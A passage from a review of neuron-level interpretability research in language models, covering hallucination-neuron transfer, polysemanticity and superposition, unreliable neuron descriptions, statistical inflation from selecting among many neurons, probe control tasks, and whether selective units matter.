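The follow-ups seem to disagree about how well the classifiers generalize. Gao and colleagues moved a classifier from trivia to biomedical questions with moderate losses. Cavus and colleagues also found AUROCs above 0.5 for all six transfers between their three question sets. The classifier trained on TriviaQA reached 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The one trained on BioASQ transferred less well, with AUROCs of 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two sets. Its balanced accuracy there was about 50%, so its cutoff separated hallucinations from correct answers no better than chance.

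Vaddi and Vaddi, however, found that their classifiers mostly failed to transfer between domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and the gap was between 0.160 and 0.294 in all five models. They concluded that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

The six domains differ greatly in task format as well as knowledge. The model answers the general questions in its own words, while the legal and science questions are multiple choice. In the financial task, it labels the sentiment of a sentence as one of three types. The other two tasks require a yes-or-no judgement, one on whether an action is wrong and the other on whether a piece of code is vulnerable. A mistaken sentiment label counts as a hallucination here, which stretches the word.

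Transfer was best between the two multiple-choice tasks, with AUROCs of 0.698 from law to science and 0.722 from science to law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning, but the shared format is a simpler explanation. The two yes-or-no tasks didn't transfer to each other, with AUROCs of 0.530 and 0.508. This is little evidence for or against the format explanation, because detection in code was already weak, at 0.585.

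The format could also explain why some classifiers did much worse than chance in a new domain. One trained on code in Nemotron, a four-billion-parameter model, had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi take such cases as evidence that neurons which signal an error in one domain signal a correct answer in another. But if a model's mistakes about code mostly occur when it answers "yes", a classifier could appear to detect hallucinations by learning to recognise "yes". If the model's moral mistakes mostly occur when it answers "no", the same classifier would rate them as less likely to be hallucinations than its correct answers. The test also had only 66 examples.

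Vankadaru and colleagues used four biomedical datasets, which helps separate the effect of format from that of subject. Two are multiple-choice exams and two are yes-or-no questions about research. In Llama 3.1 8B, transfer between datasets with the same format gave an average AUROC of 0.80, and transfer between formats gave 0.63. The averages were 0.69 and 0.56 in BioMistral and 0.65 and 0.53 in Meditron, while PMC-LLaMA showed almost no transfer of either kind. The two yes-or-no datasets come from the same collection, so format isn't the only difference in this comparison, but the results show that transfer can fail when the broad subject stays the same.

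The reference study tested one model on one task. Probes for errors in each part of a reference, such as the title or author names, had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on that part but 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, which is close to chance.

The transfer results support a limited form of generality. A classifier trained on one set of short factual questions usually works to some extent on another, but it usually fails when the model has to produce a different kind of answer. No one has yet compared several subjects in a single format and several formats in a single subject, so the effect of subject alone is unclear.

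The classifiers also transfer better than the list of neurons. When neurons were selected separately on each dataset, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Even one shared neuron is far more than chance would produce with such small sets.

There is better evidence that the classifiers generalize to base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. When Gao and colleagues applied them to the base version of each model, detection remained above chance in all six models on all three sets of real questions. The H-Neurons' weights also changed less than most during instruction training. These results suggest that the signal arises in pretraining, but they can't show that the neurons cause hallucinations at that stage.

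### What else the neurons respond to

Selectivity is the least supported part of the claim. The original training examples excluded neurons that contribute equally to right and wrong answers, or equally to all the words in a reply. This filter is useful but covers only short answers to trivia questions. None of the six studies reports what activates the H-Neurons in ordinary text such as stories, code or conversation.

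The hallucination neurons may not respond mainly to falsehood. The questions a model always gets wrong tend to be about less familiar things than the ones it always gets right, so a neuron that responds to rare names could pass every step of the selection. If the over-compliance results hold up in a comparison with random neurons, the hallucination neurons would also be less specific to hallucination, since the same few would affect how a model handles false premises, objections from users and harmful requests.

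## Why one neuron often responds to several things

A neuron that passes a test for one concept may also respond to things the test left out. Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns among the strongest examples for each neuron they sampled, and image networks have similar neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows one that responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies. Such neurons are polysemantic. (Neuroscientists usually call this property mixed selectivity.)

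### An observation and its possible causes

Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to several things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which in an MLP layer means more features than neurons. The features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, which leaves room for the extra features.

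A network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose it stores one feature along the direction (0.71, 0.71) across two neurons, and another along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron has the value 0.71 for either feature, so it is polysemantic. But this isn't superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

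Training can produce polysemantic neurons by accident. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can cause polysemanticity even when there is no shortage of neurons. In other cases, a neuron may only seem polysemantic because it responds to a single concept that the observer doesn't recognise. Someone who had never heard of tax deductions might see a neuron respond to charitable gifts, mortgage interest and business travel, and conclude that it responds to three unrelated things.

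Some apparent polysemanticity comes from spelling. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will respond to texts about both lenders and rivers. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared MLP activations for 407 ambiguous words. In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more alike for one word in two senses than for two words with the same sense. Correcting a standard polysemanticity score for this effect in GPT-2 reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They call the correction a conservative lower bound, but it leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained.

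### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress five features into two neurons and then recover them. Each feature $k$ has a direction $W_k$ in the plane of the two neurons. The network multiplies each feature's direction by its strength $x_k$, adds the results, and estimates the strengths from the sum:

$$h = \sum_k x_k W_k, \qquad x'_k = \text{ReLU}(W_k \cdot h + b_k)$$

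Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b_k$ is a constant. When all the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 lies along the first neuron's axis, the two neurons have these values when a feature is present alone at full strength:

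| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Overlap between directions causes errors. When only feature 2 is present, the product $W_1 \cdot h$ is 0.31, as if feature 1 were weakly present. A slightly negative $b_1$ can remove this error, but it can't help when features 2 and 5 are both present at full strength. Their directions add up to (0.62, 0), which is exactly what feature 1 would produce at 62% strength. This second error does little harm because it is rare. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, features 2 and 5 occur together in only 1% of inputs.

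Suppose a researcher tests the first neuron on a dataset that lacks features 2 and 5. Each input contains one feature, at a strength from 0 to 1. The neuron is positive for every input with feature 1 and negative for every input with feature 3 or 4, so its AUROC for feature 1 is 1 and it looks perfectly selective. If the researcher adds inputs with features 2 and 5, so that all five features are equally common, the AUROC falls to about 0.92, because a strong example of feature 2 can produce a higher value than a weak example of feature 1. Two-thirds of the inputs that give the neuron a positive value now contain feature 2 or 5.

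Reading the neuron's strongest examples would not reveal the problem, even on the full dataset. Only inputs with feature 1 can give a value above 0.31. With 1,000 inputs for each feature, roughly the top 690 would contain feature 1, and researchers usually read only the top 10 or 25.

Feature 1 lines up with the first neuron only because this illustration was set up that way. Rotating all five directions together would leave this network's output unchanged, so nothing makes features line up with neurons. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron, as in an MLP layer, favors this alignment. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with such a function, using ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were present 5% to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic. At frequencies in between, the network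 had both kinds of neuron. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, encountered the problem of missing data in a real model. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. The neurons they studied were the 768 coordinates of the final-layer vector for a special marker at the start of each text, not MLP neurons.

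In the Quora dataset, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. In the question-answering passages, the strongest activations came from sentences that began with dates and described events, including an air battle in 1940 and plans for a football stadium. In the novels, they came from sentences about characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings would have been different.

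To measure how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
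| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The samples are small, but the difference between top-activating and random sentences is too large to be chance. The similar results for neurons and random directions are less informative about MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that nothing about the residual stream particularly favors features lining up with single coordinates, so one wouldn't expect coordinates of a layer's output to do better than other directions.

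Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, the first being that each dataset covers a narrow and different part of the language. A linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only BERT's vectors. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore come from different regions of the space in each dataset.

This explains why the patterns differ. "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the existence of patterns to local coherence, which means that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences farthest along a direction are often neighbours, so they often share a topic even when the direction has nothing to do with it. Consistent with this, top sentences with a recognised pattern were closer to being each other's nearest neighbours than those without one. Unusual sentences also recur across neurons, and one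 question about a rap lyric was among the top ten for 56 of them. But removing the most unusual 10% of the Quora questions didn't make the illusion disappear.

The last cause is annotator error. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per set and another recorded 1.6. Differences between the annotators, as well as between the sentences, probably explain the gap.

They also found some directions that keep their meaning across datasets. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, they checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce almost no such pairs in all four, so some of these relationships are general, though most of those found in one dataset are not.

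### Descriptions written by GPT-4

Reading examples by hand is also slow. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the work for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

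In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. It listed polysemanticity and concepts that people have no words for as possible reasons for the poor scores. It also warned that the descriptions explain what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 neuron descriptions from the group that scored at least 0.8. By their count, that group covered about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total. For each description, they collected words and phrases that fit it and other text that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron responded to 64% of the phrases that fit, and only 50% of the text that activated it fit the description. The F1 score, which combines these two measures,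 was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" stayed inactive on "Thursday" but responded to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

They used a strict standard, counting any activation above zero as a response. The first neuron in the pentagon would fail it because its value on feature 2 is 0.31. OpenAI had claimed only that a high score meant covering most of a neuron's strongest responses. But the strict standard can't explain why neurons didn't respond to 36% of the phrases that did fit.

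Huang and colleagues showed how a bad description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and the description says "2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand, the error goes unnoticed about 99.5% of the time. For the same reason, a small random sample will usually miss a polysemantic neuron's second concept if that concept is rare.

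They also tested whether neurons controlled the model's output by swapping activations between prompts. If certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the values they have for the year 2000 should make the model answer "2001". Other tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tense and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about the same effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by descriptions about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts.

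Groups of neurons chosen by that last method did have strong effects. In the first layer, the best 20% accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, but that was still hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron changed the answer as predicted. Later work found neurons like this in other models, such as the state-capital neuron and the Barack Obama neuron, but Huang and colleagues' result shows that a plausible description is a poor guide to finding them.

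### Descriptions in 2025 and 2026

One response is to give a neuron several descriptions instead of one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that many neurons have no single correct description in words, partly because of polysemanticity. In *NeuronScope* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues used language models to split a neuron's description into separate conditions, group similar ones, and revise each group's description to improve its score. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The revised descriptions had average correlations of 0.39 to 0.66, an improvement of roughly 0.05 to 0.10.

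The meanings are probably more closely related than these counts suggest. One Llama neuron received six descriptions, all about programming, including two about the symbol that starts a comment in code. Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so the counts may not apply to typical neurons.

Another approach is to examine a neuron's weights instead of its activations. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) started with the scores that a neuron's weight vector gives every word in the vocabulary. They searched for nearby directions that give extreme scores to a few words and ordinary scores to the rest. They then excluded the words with extreme scores and searched again, 50 times per vector. Each direction they found is a candidate for one of the neuron's meanings.

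Each direction was tested on 80 texts written by a language model, 40 that matched the direction's description and 40 that didn't. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more on average. Between 46% and 71% of the directions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Descriptions that combined all of a neuron's directions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on activating examples, which is a clear improvement. However, in three of the four layers tested, around half the individual descriptions still failed, even though the test only required a difference in averages.

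A description can earn a fairly good score by identifying which excerpts activate a neuron, even if it doesn't identify which words do. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons and found that GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. The data files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 everywhere else, without using the description, averaged 0.227 and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule.

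The neuron descriptions contain some information. When Chen gave them to another model, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.197, which fell to 0.017 when he shuffled the descriptions between neurons. He also did not find that published rankings based on such scores were wrong. But the size of a score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of a rule that ignores the description.

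### Effects on selectivity, control and detection

A polysemantic neuron is not selective for a single concept, even if it performed well on the original dataset. Some neurons come close to having a single meaning, including a few that track which language a text is in, but showing this requires varied data and checking weak responses as well as strong ones.

Shared neurons also make it harder to control one feature alone, because changing a neuron affects every feature that depends on it. In the pentagon, setting the first neuron to zero erases feature 1, as intended, but also changes feature 3's vector from (−0.81, 0.59) to (0, 0.59). When only feature 3 is present, the network's estimates before adding the constant $b_k$ are then 0.35 for feature 3 and 0.56 for feature 2, so the wrong feature gets the higher estimate. Doubling the neuron when only feature 2 is present raises the estimate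 for feature 1 from 0.31 to 0.62.

The side effects of changing a neuron depend on which features share it and whether the test includes them. Copying activations into the neurons shared by safety and helpfulness improved one at the expense of the other, as would be expected from shared neurons. Suppressing the Barack Obama neuron left recall about Donald Trump almost intact. Changing a direction instead of a single neuron can reduce the side effects, but overlapping directions still interfere. For example, adding feature 2's direction in the pentagon also raises the estimates for features 1 and 3 by 0.31 each. Sparse autoencoders try to recover the separate directions.

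A neuron can predict a concept well even if it also responds to other things, provided they are rare in the data or activate it more weakly. The first neuron in the pentagon still has an AUROC of 0.92 for feature 1 when all five features are equally common. The sentiment unit could respond to something that never appears in film reviews and still classify 92% of them correctly. Its accuracy on other kinds of text would depend on how often that other thing appears in them.

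## How selection and weak comparisons inflate neuron claims

Varied data can reveal what else a neuron responds to, but researchers still have to choose their neurons, usually from hundreds of thousands. The neurons that score best in such a large search will look better than they are. Even if no neuron in a model were related to a label, searching all of them would find one that seemed to follow it.

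### The best of 348,160 unrelated neurons

Across $n$ examples, the correlation between a label and an unrelated neuron varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that it lands more than $z$ standard deviations from zero is at most $2e^{-z^2/2}$, so among $N$ independent neurons, an average of at most $2Ne^{-z^2/2}$ will do so. Setting this number to one and solving for $z$ gives the approximate size of the largest correlation:

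$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N)}{n}}$$

For the 348,160 MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B, the formula puts the largest correlation expected by chance at 0.37 with 200 examples and 0.12 with 2,000. These values are slightly high. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a more exact distribution, with a median of about 0.34 for 200 examples and 0.11 for 2,000. If half the examples contain the concept and the activations are bell-shaped, these medians correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.56. A researcher with 200 examples should therefore expect to find a neuron with an AUROC of about 0.70 even for a concept that the model doesn't represent.

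Sets of neurons fit even better by chance. By the same theory, the best ten of these unrelated neurons would together reach a correlation of about 0.31 with 2,000 examples. Fan and colleagues illustrate this problem with measurements of gene activity in 90 people. An L1-penalised regression picked 25 of 47,292 measurements, which predicted the activity of one further gene with a correlation of 0.92. We can't judge that result without knowing how well the best 25 unrelated measurements would have done.

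Real neurons are correlated, so a model has fewer independent chances than it has neurons. This has a limited effect because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm. If the 348,160 neurons behaved like 10,000 independent ones, the formula would give 0.31 instead of 0.37 with 200 examples. In simulations with 1,000 variables, Fan and colleagues found that strong correlations among half of them changed the result only a little.

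Correlated examples are a bigger problem, since $n$ should count only independent examples. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, used 240 test items for each type of identity. These came from only 12 pairs of personas, so it calculated significance from the 12 pairs. Treating the 240 items as independent would make the correlation expected by chance look four to five times too small.

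The same study searched 1,089 locations in the model and corrected for the search in several ways. First, it shuffled the labels many times and recorded the largest correlation anywhere in the model each time. This shows how large a correlation the search can find by chance, and it accounts for correlations between locations. The study also chose the location using some of the data and scored it on the rest. A simpler option is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) used this correction when looking for interpretable neurons in models of tabular data.

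Held-out data removes this kind of error because an accidental match in one set of examples will not recur in another. This works only if the neurons are selected without using the held-out examples. If a researcher selects neurons using all the data and then splits it to train and test a classifier, the test score is still inflated. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) avoided this by selecting the neurons again within each training set. The sentiment and hallucination studies also tested detection on new examples, so chance matches can't explain their main results.

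However, a neuron can pass all of these checks without differing much from the rest of its layer. The planning study correlated the 5,120 coordinates of one layer's MLP output in Qwen 3.5 27B with two measures of problem difficulty. After correcting for multiple tests, it classified 2,643 coordinates as selective for one measure and 2,317 for the other, together 97% of the layer. The correlations were real, but having one did not distinguish a coordinate from most others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, which more data and better statistics reduce, from non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More held-out data does not resolve non-identifiability.

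### How L1 selection chooses between similar neurons

Suppose two neurons, A and B, are exact copies. A linear probe's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each give the same prediction. The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, is also the same in all three cases. The L2 penalty, which adds up their squares, is 1 when one neuron has all the weight and 0.5 when the two share it evenly, so minimising it spreads the weight across both neurons.

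Real neurons are rarely exact copies, and small differences then decide the outcome. Let A and B have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and correlations of 0.61 and 0.60 with the label. For a linear regression on standardised activations with an L1 penalty of strength 0.3, A alone would get a weight of

$$w_A = 0.61 - 0.3 = 0.31$$

B enters the probe only if its correlation with what A leaves unexplained exceeds the penalty. That quantity is

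$$0.60 - 0.98 \times 0.31 \approx 0.296$$

Suppose a probe with an L1 penalty of 0.3 is fitted to two nearly identical neurons, A and B. After accounting for A, B's remaining correlation with the concept is just below 0.3, so B gets a weight of zero. With 200 examples, sampling noise can easily reverse a gap of 0.01 between the two neurons' correlations. If a new sample gives A a correlation of 0.60 and B 0.61, the probe keeps B and drops A. Its predictions hardly change, but the published list of neurons changes completely. An L2 penalty of the same strength would have given A and B weights of 0.28 and 0.25 in the first sample.

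The same thing can happen throughout a model. If each selected neuron came from a pair of interchangeable ones, two runs would agree on about half their choices, a Jaccard overlap of about a third. With groups of five, it would be about 0.11. Cavus and colleagues found higher overlaps than this for hallucination neurons, so their selection was not entirely arbitrary. The highest correlation between each selected neuron and any unselected one ranged from 0.61 to 0.97. Neurons correlated at 0.97 are close to the example above, but those at 0.61 may not be interchangeable at all.

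An L1 penalty alone tends to select one feature from a correlated group, so in 2018 Dalvi and colleagues combined it with an L2 penalty, an approach called the elastic net. The strengths of the two penalties directly affect how the neurons rank, but accuracy gives little help in choosing them. On English parts of speech, the team's classifier scored 94.01% without penalties and 93.40% with the chosen penalties, and many other settings scored in between.

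In their study of made-up references, Chen and colleagues selected neurons with an elastic net and kept only those that recurred across resamples. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron recurred often enough to pass. This is good evidence against chance selection, although the neurons may still track something that merely accompanies errors. Requiring recurrence can also hide a real signal. If each resample selects only one of five interchangeable neurons, each neuron appears in about 20% of resamples, and a 60% threshold rejects all five.

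### Cutoffs that guarantee a small set

A claim that a concept depends on few neurons needs a rule for which neurons count, and some rules guarantee a small number, most simply by fixing it in advance. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) selected the top 1,000 units in Llama 3 for each personality trait it studied. That is a reasonable way to compare where the traits' units lie, but it can't show that a trait has about 1,000 units, because the same rule would select 1,000 for a random label.

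A percentile cutoff has a similar effect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons that respond differently to different languages by measuring how much each neuron's activations overlapped between groups of languages. It set its cutoff at a low percentile of the overlaps across all neurons, so some overlaps would fall below it even if every neuron treated all languages nearly alike.

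Other rules stop when a probe on the selected neurons performs nearly as well as a probe on all the neurons, so the count depends on the tolerance chosen. Durrani and colleagues reported results for two tolerances.

| Task in BERT, out of 9,984 neurons | Within 0.5 points of full accuracy | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 | 250 |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 | 600 |
| Syntactic role of each word | 1,500 | 698 |

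The order of the tasks stays the same, which supports the conclusion that syntax is spread across more neurons than parts of speech. But the individual counts depend partly on the chosen tolerance, and the count for syntactic roles falls by more than half when the tolerance rises by 1.5 points.

The greatest risk comes from adjusting a cutoff after seeing the result, as in the knowledge-neuron and truth-neuron studies. The small number of neurons then reflects the researcher's choice and is no evidence of how the model stores anything. The number is informative if the researcher either fixes the selection rule beforehand and reports how many neurons pass when the labels are shuffled, or plots accuracy against the number of neurons.

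It's unclear how much the pressure to publish positive findings contributes to these choices. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a parallel with psychology, where flexible analysis produced many false positives, but it does not measure how many unsuccessful neuron searches go unpublished. Even without such pressure, a careful researcher who reports the best of many neurons will make the errors above.

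### Good probes with bad rankings

Many studies train a probe, rank neurons by their importance to it, and judge the ranking by how well the same kind of probe does with only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that a high score could come from a good ranking or from a good probe. To separate the two, they tested each of two probes with the top neurons from the other's ranking. They also tried a ranking that used no probe, reversed versions of all three rankings, and a random order, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

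In nearly half the combinations, top-ranked neurons beat random ones and random ones beat bottom-ranked ones, as hoped, whichever probe did the scoring. In the rest, one probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked ones. Someone comparing the two methods in the usual way would have credited the winner with finding better neurons, even though it had been given random or bottom-ranked ones. Each probe still usually did better with a ranking than with its reverse, so the rankings did contain information.

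One probe models each neuron's activations as a bell curve, and the other is a linear classifier. The bell-curve probe was more accurate, partly because it memorised which words go with which labels. Its ranking of neurons was also better for small sets. The linear classifier was more accurate with a few neurons from the bell-curve probe's ranking than with the same number from its own.

Their second objection was that a probe finds information the network contains, whether or not the network uses it. They tested use by shifting neurons toward the values typical of another label. If $q(z)$ is the average activation vector for words with label $z$, such as past tense, they changed the chosen neurons by

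$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\big(q(z') - q(z)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is larger for higher-ranked neurons. A successful change turns "makes" into "made" and not into "make" or "prepared". The table gives the share of words that changed in the intended way in the last layer of multilingual BERT, with the number of neurons needed to reach that level.

| Ranking | English tense | Spanish number |
|---|---|---|
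| Linear probe | 51% with 60 neurons | 23% with 150 |
| Bell-curve probe | 41% with 120 | 16% with 140 |
| Difference in averages, no probe | 46% with 30 | 40% with 80 |

The bell-curve probe had been the better detector with few neurons, but its ranking worked worst for changing the output. The third ranking may have done better partly because the test moves neurons by the same difference in averages that the ranking uses. Using that ranking also caused more unintended errors, which suggests that some of its neurons serve other purposes.

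### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. For part-of-speech labelling, they created a control task that gives each word a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be a preposition. These labels have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Researchers call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

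They tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units lowered the control score to 80.6% and the real score only to 97.2%. The control can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had the larger gap between real and control scores, 31.4 points against 26.0.

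Critics have objected to how the control works. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control, so the two tasks reward different abilities. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with a control score of 74.48%, only 19.8 points below its real score. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, though another test had indicated the opposite. The paper explains that a representation that identifies the word already contains what the control task needs, so a high control score doesn't always come from the probe itself.

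A control is more convincing when it leaves one suspected shortcut available to the probe and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state, copied from a model's written reasoning, would help the model solve a problem directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising position. To test this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which position can't explain. Shuffling labels within each dataset would similarly test whether hallucination classifiers have only learned to recognise the dataset.

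A probe that uses fewer neurons can also memorise less. For parts of speech in BERT, Durrani and colleagues found that the gap between accuracy on the real task and on a control task was 14.5 points with all 9,984 neurons and 31.7 points with the top 400. The larger gap makes the detection result for those 400 neurons more believable, but it doesn't show that a different 400 would do worse.

### Are selective units important?

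Researchers often assume that a neuron with a clear preference must matter to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in networks that classify images. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes, its selectivity is

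$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

This selectivity measure is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The study then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's errors increased.

In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, there was no evidence that selective units mattered more.

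These results show that a unit's clear preference is not evidence of its importance, and Wang and colleagues later found the same for this index in RoBERTa. But the results don't show that selective units are useless, because removing one unit does little if others carry the same information. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a follow-up that removed many units together found selectivity mildly beneficial. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for whole classes, such as "dog", and left open whether their result applies to features such as fur.

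Removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop such units. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalising selectivity during training, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. *Position* (2026) cites their work as showing that selective neurons can harm performance, and regards selectivity as a side effect of training. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning early in training. A unit may therefore help the network learn but do little once training is over.

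### From weak comparisons to strong ones

A result supports different conclusions about the chosen neurons depending on what the researcher compared them with. The table lists these comparisons from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | What it rules out if the chosen neurons do better | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Any neurons would give the same result |
| Random neurons from the whole model | Any equal number of neurons would do | The chosen neurons are in more influential layers |
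| Random neurons from the same layers | Depth alone explains the result | The chosen neurons are just more active, or have close substitutes |
| Unselected neurons that closely follow the chosen ones | Near-copies would do as well | A combination of many other neurons does better |
| A direction, or a probe on the full layer | A weighted combination of neurons describes the concept better | The method finds such neurons in any network |
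| The same method on an untrained network | The result comes from the input, the architecture or the method alone | Other neurons in the trained network do as well |

As with the 2021 edits to facts, a random set of neurons may fail simply because it is less active than the chosen neurons. Drawing the random neurons from the same layers removes only part of that difference.

The number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. If the chosen neurons beat all $B$ random sets, the smallest justifiable p-value is $1/(B+1)$. This is 0.25 for three sets, as in Radwan's study of valence axes, and just under 0.05 for 20.

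Cavus and colleagues proposed the most direct test of uniqueness, a comparison with closely correlated neurons, but didn't run it. The test would find the unselected neuron whose activity best follows that of each selected neuron, then suppress these partners instead. An equal effect would show that the selected neurons aren't special. A smaller effect would be harder to interpret, because two neurons can be active on the same inputs, and so detect the concept equally well, but have different output vectors that change the model's behaviour in different ways.

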